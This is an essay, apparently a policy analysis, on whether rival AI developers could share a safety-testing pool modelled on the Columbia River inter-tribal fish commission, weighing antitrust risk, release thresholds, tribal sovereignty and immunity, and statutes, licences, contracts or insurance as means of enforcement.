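In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on working with competitors. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge, such as those whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into writing new ones, as the law firm DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports. The FTC invited comments on new technologies, including information sharing, and several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work.

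The old market-share limit would have been little help to a pool of leading developers, but the agencies have sometimes allowed more collaboration to meet a particular public need. Pillsbury, another law firm, cites their statement during the COVID-19 pandemic that they would accept certain collaborations to protect public health. The agencies were also lenient about companies exchanging technical information about cyber threats. Congress wrote an exemption for such exchanges into law in 2015, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar one for information about the risks of advanced AI.

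The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but thought new guidance would help. One objected that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it may respond to a collaboration they are planning. Such a letter could reassure a pool's members about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't stop a customer from suing.

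### Is the fear worse than the law?

Felstead argued in 2025 that legal uncertainty can deter safety work that the law would probably allow. He thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports. But a company's chief lawyer also has to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who can ignore a federal agency's assurances. Refusing to cooperate carries none of those legal risks, even if it leaves a dangerous model less well tested.

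The events of September 2026 will have made lawyers more cautious. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Filing a lawsuit is easy and proves nothing about the law, but this one shows how quickly a suit can follow such statements.

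The 2025 cross-tests, the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement and METR's pilot are evidence against Felstead's argument, because all three went ahead without an exemption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei that the companies didn't need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep smaller rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The idea had some support in Congress, where senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

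Nobody seems to have published a list of safety projects that lawyers stopped, and the companies that complain about competition law would benefit if it were looser. Still, their complaint is plausible for joint testing, which is probably legal but unfamiliar. It is much weaker for a joint slowdown, which lawyers may be right to oppose.

### Sharing a test method

The legal risk to a pool would depend heavily on what its members did together. If four developers designed a better simulation for measuring whether a model helps novices carry out an attack, and published the method, customers would lose nothing, any company could use the simulation, and the work would fall well within the 1993 Act.

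The members should keep prices and launch plans out of their meetings, and each should remain free to use other tests. An agreement to use only the pool's method could discourage developers from competing through stricter testing. If part of the test has to stay secret, the pool could offer to run it on outsiders' models at cost. That would protect the questions without giving the members an advantage that newcomers couldn't obtain.

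### Sharing a rival's score before release

Suppose the pool tells its members that one developer's unreleased model solved 20% of a difficult set of hacking tasks. A rival whose next model solves 35% learns that it has a comfortable lead. It could then postpone its launch, raise its price or spend less on improvements, which would leave the two companies' customers worse off even though the companies hadn't agreed to anything.

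Sharing one model's test results with a rival also has little safety benefit, because the rival can't fix that model. If the pool's staff find an attack on one model that might defeat other models' safeguards, the other developers need to know about the attack, but they don't need the first model's score or release date.

Removing the developer's name only partly hides whose result it is. Each recipient in a pool of four knows that the result isn't its own, which leaves three possibilities. If two of those companies have just released models, the result probably belongs to the third. Averages have a similar weakness. Until they withdrew it in 2023, the federal agencies had a rule of thumb for health-care surveys that required data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of any average and all the data more than three months old. A pool of four would have been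 too small, and for a developer that released a model every 13 weeks, a three-month-old score would usually describe a model already on sale.

The simplest solution is to give a model's score only to its developer until release, then publish it to customers and rivals at the same time. The pool's board would have to accept that its staff know scores the board cannot see until release.

### Agreeing not to release above a threshold

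The schedule proposed earlier for attack simulations included an agreement to release the most dangerous models only to vetted customers. This might do more for public safety than sharing test methods, but it is much riskier legally. Competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they sell, so a court might condemn the agreement without considering the reason for it, and the 1993 Act probably wouldn't protect it.

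Felstead examines a related proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who describe four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each developer decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A contract between the developers to pause together carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test would also oblige its rivals to stop work on similar models. If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

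A pool would most resemble the common auditor. Its schedule would be somewhat safer under competition law than Alaga and Schuett's version because it would restrict only the developer whose model crossed the threshold. But four competitors would still have chosen that threshold together. As Felstead notes, the features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, also help prove that an agreement exists.

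The developers could lower the risk if each wrote a threshold into its own safety framework and contracted separately with the pool to test against it. The pool would report whether a model had crossed its developer's threshold. Customers could compare the thresholds, and a developer might win business by setting a stricter one. But any developer could relax its threshold under pressure from a rival that had pulled ahead, and a joint limit is supposed to remove that pressure. If all four met in private and then announced identical thresholds, a court might still infer an agreement.

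The ten-working-day wait suggested earlier would be easier to justify because it is short. It would still delay a product, so the developers should ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before promising to wait.

A firm threshold would be safest if a legislature imposed it. The catch limits on the Columbia also restrict output, but governments agreed to them and a court order makes them binding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI development. Such a law could turn a pool's measurements into binding limits without the developers having to agree among themselves when to hold back a product.

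## Sovereignty and treaty rights: why companies stand in a different position

The four tribes already had treaties behind them when they negotiated catch limits, while developers would have to wait for a legislature to act. This difference is the main objection to using the fish commission as a model for a testing pool. The case for the model is an argument from analogy, which runs roughly like this:

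1. Several separate authorities face a task that none of them can do well alone.
2. Four tribes in that position pooled their staff and kept their authority, and it worked.
3. Developers are in a relevantly similar position.
4. Pooling staff while keeping authority should therefore work for developers.

A difference between tribes and developers weakens the argument for this model only if it means developers lack something that made the commission work. For example, the difference between salmon and software matters only if the commission succeeded because of something specific to fish.

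### Could each developer manage alone?

None of the tribes could easily afford a full set of specialists. The largest developers probably could, if they were willing to outbid everyone else, but they would have more trouble getting outsiders to believe the results.

Suppose one model in ten has a serious problem, and a developer announces a clean result for every sound model and for half of the bad ones. Out of 100 models, it would announce 95 clean results, and five of them would be wrong. A customer who heard a clean result should still put the chance of a serious problem at about 5%. If a more reliable tester cleared only one bad model in ten, the chance would be about 1%. The main thing developers struggle to do alone, then, is persuade other people. A pool would help them do this only if outsiders trusted it more than they trusted its members.

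### Did the commission work?

The commission has lasted for nearly fifty years and its members still rely on its staff, but the salmon have done less well. In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2026), Judge Michael Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon wrote that 13 populations of salmon and steelhead affected by the federal dams are listed as threatened or endangered under federal law. He found that the dams kill more of the interior basin's fish than anything else does.

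The commission doesn't run the dams, so it would be unfair to blame it. But it "worked" only in the sense that the tribes got good data, a shared police force and a stronger position in negotiations. A testing pool could have the same limited success, producing excellent evaluations while the models kept getting more dangerous.

### Where the authority comes from

The main problem is the claim that developers are in a similar position to the tribes. Tribal authority is inherent. In *Ito v. Copper River Native Association*, Justice Henderson of the Alaska Supreme Court (2024) quoted an old description of tribes as political communities "retaining their original natural rights." Tribal authority is less secure than this sounds, because federal law also gives Congress almost complete power over tribes. But courts will not assume that Congress means to reduce tribal self-government unless it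 makes that intent plain.

A company exists because a state registered it, and that state's law determines what its directors may do and whom they serve. Directors answer mainly to shareholders. Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law, which governs many of these companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose.

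This difference affects how much respect a member's vote deserves. Equal votes on the commission protect a small tribe from being governed by a larger one. In a testing pool, they would protect a company from its competitors. That is worth doing, but a legislature that overrode the arrangement would not take away anyone's self-government.

A tribe's vote also represents its members, who can complain about a fishing season to a government they helped choose. People whom a model might harm usually have no vote at any of the companies, so agreement among four developers is poor evidence that the public would agree.

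### How a treaty right binds outsiders

The tribes can use their treaties against parties outside the commission. CRITFC recounts that in 1976 a federal court held that the government had to consider the treaty fishing right when judging how dam operations affected salmon. In a later case about culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads, Washington State received what Berger describes as a sweeping order to rebuild structures that blocked migrating salmon. The appeals court reasoned that a right to catch fish implied that there would be enough fish to catch. The Supreme Court split evenly in 2018, which left the order in place.

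The agreement of December 2023 was meant to pause the environmental groups' lawsuit over the dams for five years, but the federal government withdrew after 18 months. Before the withdrawal, the Department of the Interior's *Historic and Ongoing Impacts of Federal Dams* (2024) fulfilled one of the agreement's promises by describing the harm the dams had done to the tribes.

The treaties did not prevent the withdrawal, and they played a smaller part in what followed than one might expect. Earthjustice, which represents the groups, says the court lifted the pause in September 2025, the same day the groups asked. On 25 February 2026 Simon ordered federal agencies to spill more water over eight dams so that young salmon could avoid the turbines. According to Schick (2026), in *Judge orders protective measures for Columbia River salmon*, the order largely restored the measures in the cancelled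 deal.

Simon based the order on the Endangered Species Act rather than the treaties. The four tribes weren't plaintiffs, but they offered arguments as friends of the court. In cases under the Act, judges generally can't weigh a protected species against other public interests. Simon added that if he could, the treaties would be a strong reason to grant the order, because the fishing right includes protecting the fish so that there are some to catch.

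Other tribes in the basin were on both sides of the case. *Judge orders feds to resume salmon protections* (Montesano, 2026) lists the Spokane and Coeur d'Alene tribes with the plaintiffs and two others, from Montana and Idaho, with the defendants.

The broken agreement was still useful as evidence. Some defendants wanted less spill in August, when fewer fish are migrating. Simon pointed out that the government had agreed in 2023 to maintain the same summer levels until the end of the month, so it could hardly argue that they were unworkable. If a developer left a testing pool, its past participation might show that a three-week test was practical, but that evidence would be useful in court only if some law required the test.

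Even with such a law, enforcement can be very slow. The lawsuit began in 2001, and a developer might release a hundred models in the time it has lasted. The government appealed Simon's order on 27 March, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service*. Simon had already refused to suspend the order during an appeal, but the government requested a suspension again on 7 April, according to The Daily World.

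### Bodies that share their members' immunity

Sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a government without its consent, unless a higher authority allows it. American tribes have this immunity, and courts often extend it to organisations that tribes create together. Berger describes several such cases, along with related exemptions from federal law:

- ***White v. University of California* (2014).** Twelve Kumeyaay tribes had formed a committee to recover their ancestors' remains. Three professors sued to stop the university from handing over two ancient skeletons. The court held that the committee shared the tribes' immunity, and that the case couldn't continue without it.
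- ***Amerind Risk Management Corp. v. Malaterre* (2011).** Three tribes had obtained a federal charter for an insurance pool that served tribes and their housing authorities. The court found the pool immune, partly because it wasn't an ordinary insurance business.
- ***Dille v. Council of Energy Resource Tribes* (1986).** Federal law on employment discrimination exempts tribes. The court applied the exemption to a council through which 39 tribes managed their energy resources.
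- **The Great Lakes overtime case (1993).** The court held that federal overtime rules didn't cover game wardens working for the Great Lakes Indian Fish and Wildlife Commission. It thought tribes should be free to manage their own police unless Congress clearly said otherwise.

The overtime case is the closest to the Columbia commission's situation because the commission's officers do similar work. But when Berger wrote, no court had considered whether an inter-tribal wildlife body was immune from lawsuits, so the commission's immunity is a reasonable inference rather than a settled fact.

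Alaska's highest court took a narrower view of immunity in *Runyon v. Association of Village Council Presidents* (2004), in which parents sued a non-profit run by 56 Native villages over injuries to their children in its preschool programme. The court denied the non-profit immunity because the villages would not have to pay a judgment against it from their own money. It overruled that decision in 2024 in *Ito*, where a fired employee had sued an inter-tribal health organisation. Henderson explained that judges must now consider the organisation's purpose, how the tribes created it, how far they control it, whether they meant to share their immunity, and how its finances relate to theirs. Among the states whose courts had considered the question, only New York still treated the financial test as decisive.

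The Alaska court went further in August 2026, in a case that a member tribe had brought against its own inter-tribal body. The Tanana Chiefs Conference, which has 42 member communities, had voted to remove its president. Dot Lake Village claimed that the vote broke the bylaws, and the village also passed a resolution giving up any immunity it had lent to the Conference. *Dot Lake Village v. Dená Nená Henash* (Oravec, 2026) held that no single member could cancel immunity that the Conference held on behalf of them all. The village lost and had to pay $11,888 in legal fees. It had not sued any individual officials, whom immunity doesn't protect if they act without any authority.

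A testing pool would have no immunity from lawsuits, so a developer that disliked a report could sue it for defamation. If defending such suits cost $5 million a year, that would take an eighth of the $40 million budget imagined earlier. Members could promise in their contracts not to sue over findings that the staff made in good faith. But customers wouldn't have signed those contracts, and someone harmed by a model that the pool had cleared might sue it for negligence.

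The lack of immunity would also have an advantage, since people might reasonably trust a pool more if they could take it to court. Dot Lake couldn't get a court to decide whether its own organisation had followed its rules, but a developer could, and so could an evaluator whom the pool fired for reporting bad news.

### Members that can be bought

Nobody can buy the Yakama Nation as they could a company, and the tribe can't dissolve itself and start again under another name to escape its obligations. In 1954, Congress passed a law ending federal recognition of the Klamath Tribes in Oregon, but a federal appeals court later held that Klamath members still had their treaty rights to hunt and fish. Congress restored recognition in 1986.

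Companies often merge, fail or sell their assets. Suppose a pool member expects its unreleased model to do badly in a test, so a week beforehand it sells the model to a new company with the same owners. The member is still bound by its contract with the pool, but it no longer has anything to test. American courts can treat an obvious sham as a breach, but only if someone sues. A genuine sale to an outsider would be harder to challenge, because a company that buys another's assets generally doesn't take on the seller's promises.

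The contract should therefore cover companies under common ownership and forbid the sale of an untested model unless the buyer accepts the same terms. Even then, a bankruptcy court can release a failing company from contracts that burden it, and a struggling developer may also be the most tempted to skimp on testing.

### Are developers more like the dam operators?

A deeper objection is that the analogy compares developers to the wrong party. The tribes are trying to protect salmon from damage caused mostly by others. The Department of the Interior concluded that the dams had transferred wealth away from the tribes by turning the river over to other economic uses. Developers, by contrast, create the risk that a shared testing pool would measure, so they are more like dam operators assessing the harm from their own dams.

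Something close to that already has a long record. The National Marine Fisheries Service, a federal agency, has to write a biological opinion on whether a plan for running the federal dams would jeopardise protected fish. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, courts found fault with the opinions of 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2014, and with a 2010 supplement. In February, Simon made a preliminary finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win against the 2020 opinion too.

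In 2004 and 2020 the agency adopted a new way of judging jeopardy, and both times it concluded that the dams would not jeopardise the fish. Its other opinions had found that they would unless the operators made changes. The 2004 method treated the dams' existence as part of the baseline and counted only the harm from decisions that the operators were free to make. This left out most of the harm, so the dams' effect looked much smaller.

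Developers could do the same with the attack simulations described earlier. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without any AI model, and three successive models raise the success rate.

| | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | | |
| Model A | 29% | 9 points | 9 points |
| Model B | 38% | 9 points | 18 points |
| Model C | 47% | 9 points | 27 points |

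Under the schedule suggested earlier, an increase of less than 10 points allows a normal release. If the pool compared each model with the one before, all three would pass. If it compared each with no model at all, the developer would have to strengthen safeguards for Model B and restrict Model C to vetted customers. Comparing with the previous model has a reasonable argument behind it, since attackers can already use that model, but developers would have an obvious interest in accepting that argument. The pool's founding contracts should therefore set the baseline as no model and require approval from outside the member companies to change it.

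A pool would have a worse conflict of interest than the fisheries agency. The agency doesn't run the dams, but the pool's board would consist of the companies whose products it tested.

The roles aren't completely opposite, because the tribes catch salmon too. The federal government argued that some of the plaintiffs in the dam case also caught fish, and Simon answered that the dams did much more damage. Still, the commission helps plan and police fishing by its members, which is a form of self-restraint. A tribe that overfishes loses some of its own future catch. A developer that releases a dangerous model may lose customers, but most of the harm could fall on people who have never dealt with the company.

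Small governments may be the closest counterpart in AI to the four tribes. They answer to their citizens and can make laws for their own territory, but few could afford a full team of evaluators. Several governments could share a team, and each could decide for itself how to act on the results. Developers would then face informed opponents, as dam operators do on the Columbia. The shared team could exist alongside a developers' pool, and the two could check each other's tests.

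### Borrowing only the methods

A defender of the analogy can reply that developers would borrow only the commission's working methods, which don't depend on who caused what damage. Laboratories can share equipment without being sovereign, and anyone can write down which powers they have delegated.

We can test this reply by imagining that the four tribes lost their treaty rights tomorrow. The genetics laboratory could still match a salmon to its parents, and the commissioners could still meet and vote. But the states, which now share their data and forecasting models with the tribes under a court order, would have much less reason to do so. They could also close the river to tribal fishers far more easily. The tribes would keep most of the methods they use among themselves but lose those that need outsiders' cooperation.

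The reply therefore works for shared staff, jointly owned tests and limited delegation, but not for thresholds that a government promises to respect or for any limit on developers outside the pool.

Developers could also borrow from another industry instead of a fish commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. Like AI developers, these utilities create the risk being examined. But most of them had regional monopolies and weren't competing for customers, and a federal regulator already had power over every plant. The nuclear institute is the better guide to self-inspection, but the fish commissions are more useful for learning how members can share staff and still disagree.

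### What could replace a treaty right

To replace the treaties, developers would need some other source of duties that reached beyond the pool's willing members and that somebody could enforce. These are the main candidates:

| Source of the duty | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty fishing right | Federal and state governments, and some landowners | The tribes and the federal government, in court | A clear act of Congress |
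| Statute | Every developer the law covers | A regulator, and outsiders if the law lets them sue | Repeal |
| Licence | Every developer that needs one to sell its models | The agency that issues it | The agency revokes it or changes its terms |
| Contract | Developers that sign | The parties, and anyone else the contract names | Notice, breach or bankruptcy |
| Insurance | Developers that buy cover | The insurer, through its prices or a refusal to renew | The policy expires |

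A statute looks like the best replacement for treaty rights. The Endangered Species Act lets private citizens sue to enforce it, and environmental groups without treaty rights used it to change how the dams operate. An AI law could require that an approved body test a model before its release, and let state attorneys general ask a court to stop any release that lacks this test. Giving rival developers the same power would be riskier, since they might use it to delay each other's launches. European law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, though it doesn't require developers to share testers.

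An ordinary majority can repeal a statute, and the biological opinions show that an agency can also weaken one by changing how it measures harm. So the law would need to include some rules for measuring harm, or at least let outsiders challenge the agency's method.

**A licence** would be harder to ignore, because a developer couldn't sell its model without one. But the agency would have great power over each company and could use it for reasons unrelated to safety. The sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how disruptive such power can be. Unlike the tribes, who reserved a right they already had, a licensed company has only the permission the government gives it.

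**Contracts** are available now, and they suit the details of testing. A pool could also give some outsiders, such as a state attorney general or a large customer, the right to enforce its contracts, so that its members couldn't all quietly agree to drop a test. But no contract can bind a developer that refuses to sign.

Insurance could influence some of those developers if customers or lenders required them to carry it. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would want honest tests and could charge more for a model without them. The nuclear utilities' own insurer has considered the institute's assessments when setting premiums. This works less well for catastrophes, because every policy caps what the insurer pays.

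Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The expected harm is $11 million a year. If the policy pays no more than $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $1.1 million. The premium would reflect about a tenth of the expected harm, and the insurer would have little reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst outcomes.

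The most promising combination is probably a short statute that requires testing, with contracts to settle how the pool does it. Until a legislature passes that statute, a pool would be in roughly the position of the 2023 agreement without the Endangered Species Act behind it, and might work well for as long as everyone wanted it to.

### Is it fair to borrow from the tribes?

One objection to the comparison is that talk of consensus and retained authority can make a business arrangement sound like an alliance of governments. A developer might then describe a safety law as an attack on its independence, although governments routinely regulate products. Oregon's fishing rules were different because they restricted a right that another people had reserved by treaty, and AI developers have no such right.

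The comparison can also make a long struggle look like a management technique. The commission exists partly because the states arrested tribal fishers and the federal government flooded their fishing places. Many of the basin's tribes also understand caring for salmon as a duty, which has no equivalent in a testing contract. The Department of the Interior recounts a creation story in which Salmon was the first to offer his body to feed the humans. The Creator then took away the animals' speech and made humans responsible for speaking for them.

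Outsiders have often taken what they found useful from tribes. *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Havasupai Tribe sued after learning that researchers had used members' blood samples, collected for a diabetes study, in unrelated genetic research. It also mentions an 1890 recording of the Passamaquoddy language that the tribe regained access to only in the 1980s. Copying a voting rule from a public document is far less serious, because the tribes still have the rule. But developers, like those earlier outsiders, would be benefiting from tribal work without asking, and perhaps without giving anything back.

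There is still a good case for borrowing from the commissions. Writers on government have long drawn lessons from Swiss cantons and American states. Berger points out that legal scholars have paid almost no attention to the organisations that tribes build together, and leaving those out would suggest that tribal governments have nothing to teach anyone else. The comparison seems fair if it keeps the history in view and doesn't imply that companies have a status they lack. A pool's founders could also hire current or former commission staff as advisers, who would know things about sharing a laboratory that aren't written in any constitution.

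The tribes have their own interest in how developers test AI. Gray and colleagues report that tribal leaders are underrepresented in national discussions of the technology. They also describe a fluent Navajo speaker who tried ChatGPT and found it confidently produced words that don't exist in the language. Errors like these could harm efforts to revive a language, and an evaluator who doesn't speak it would miss them. A pool could pay speakers to write tests for such errors and leave the tribe in control of the recordings and answers.
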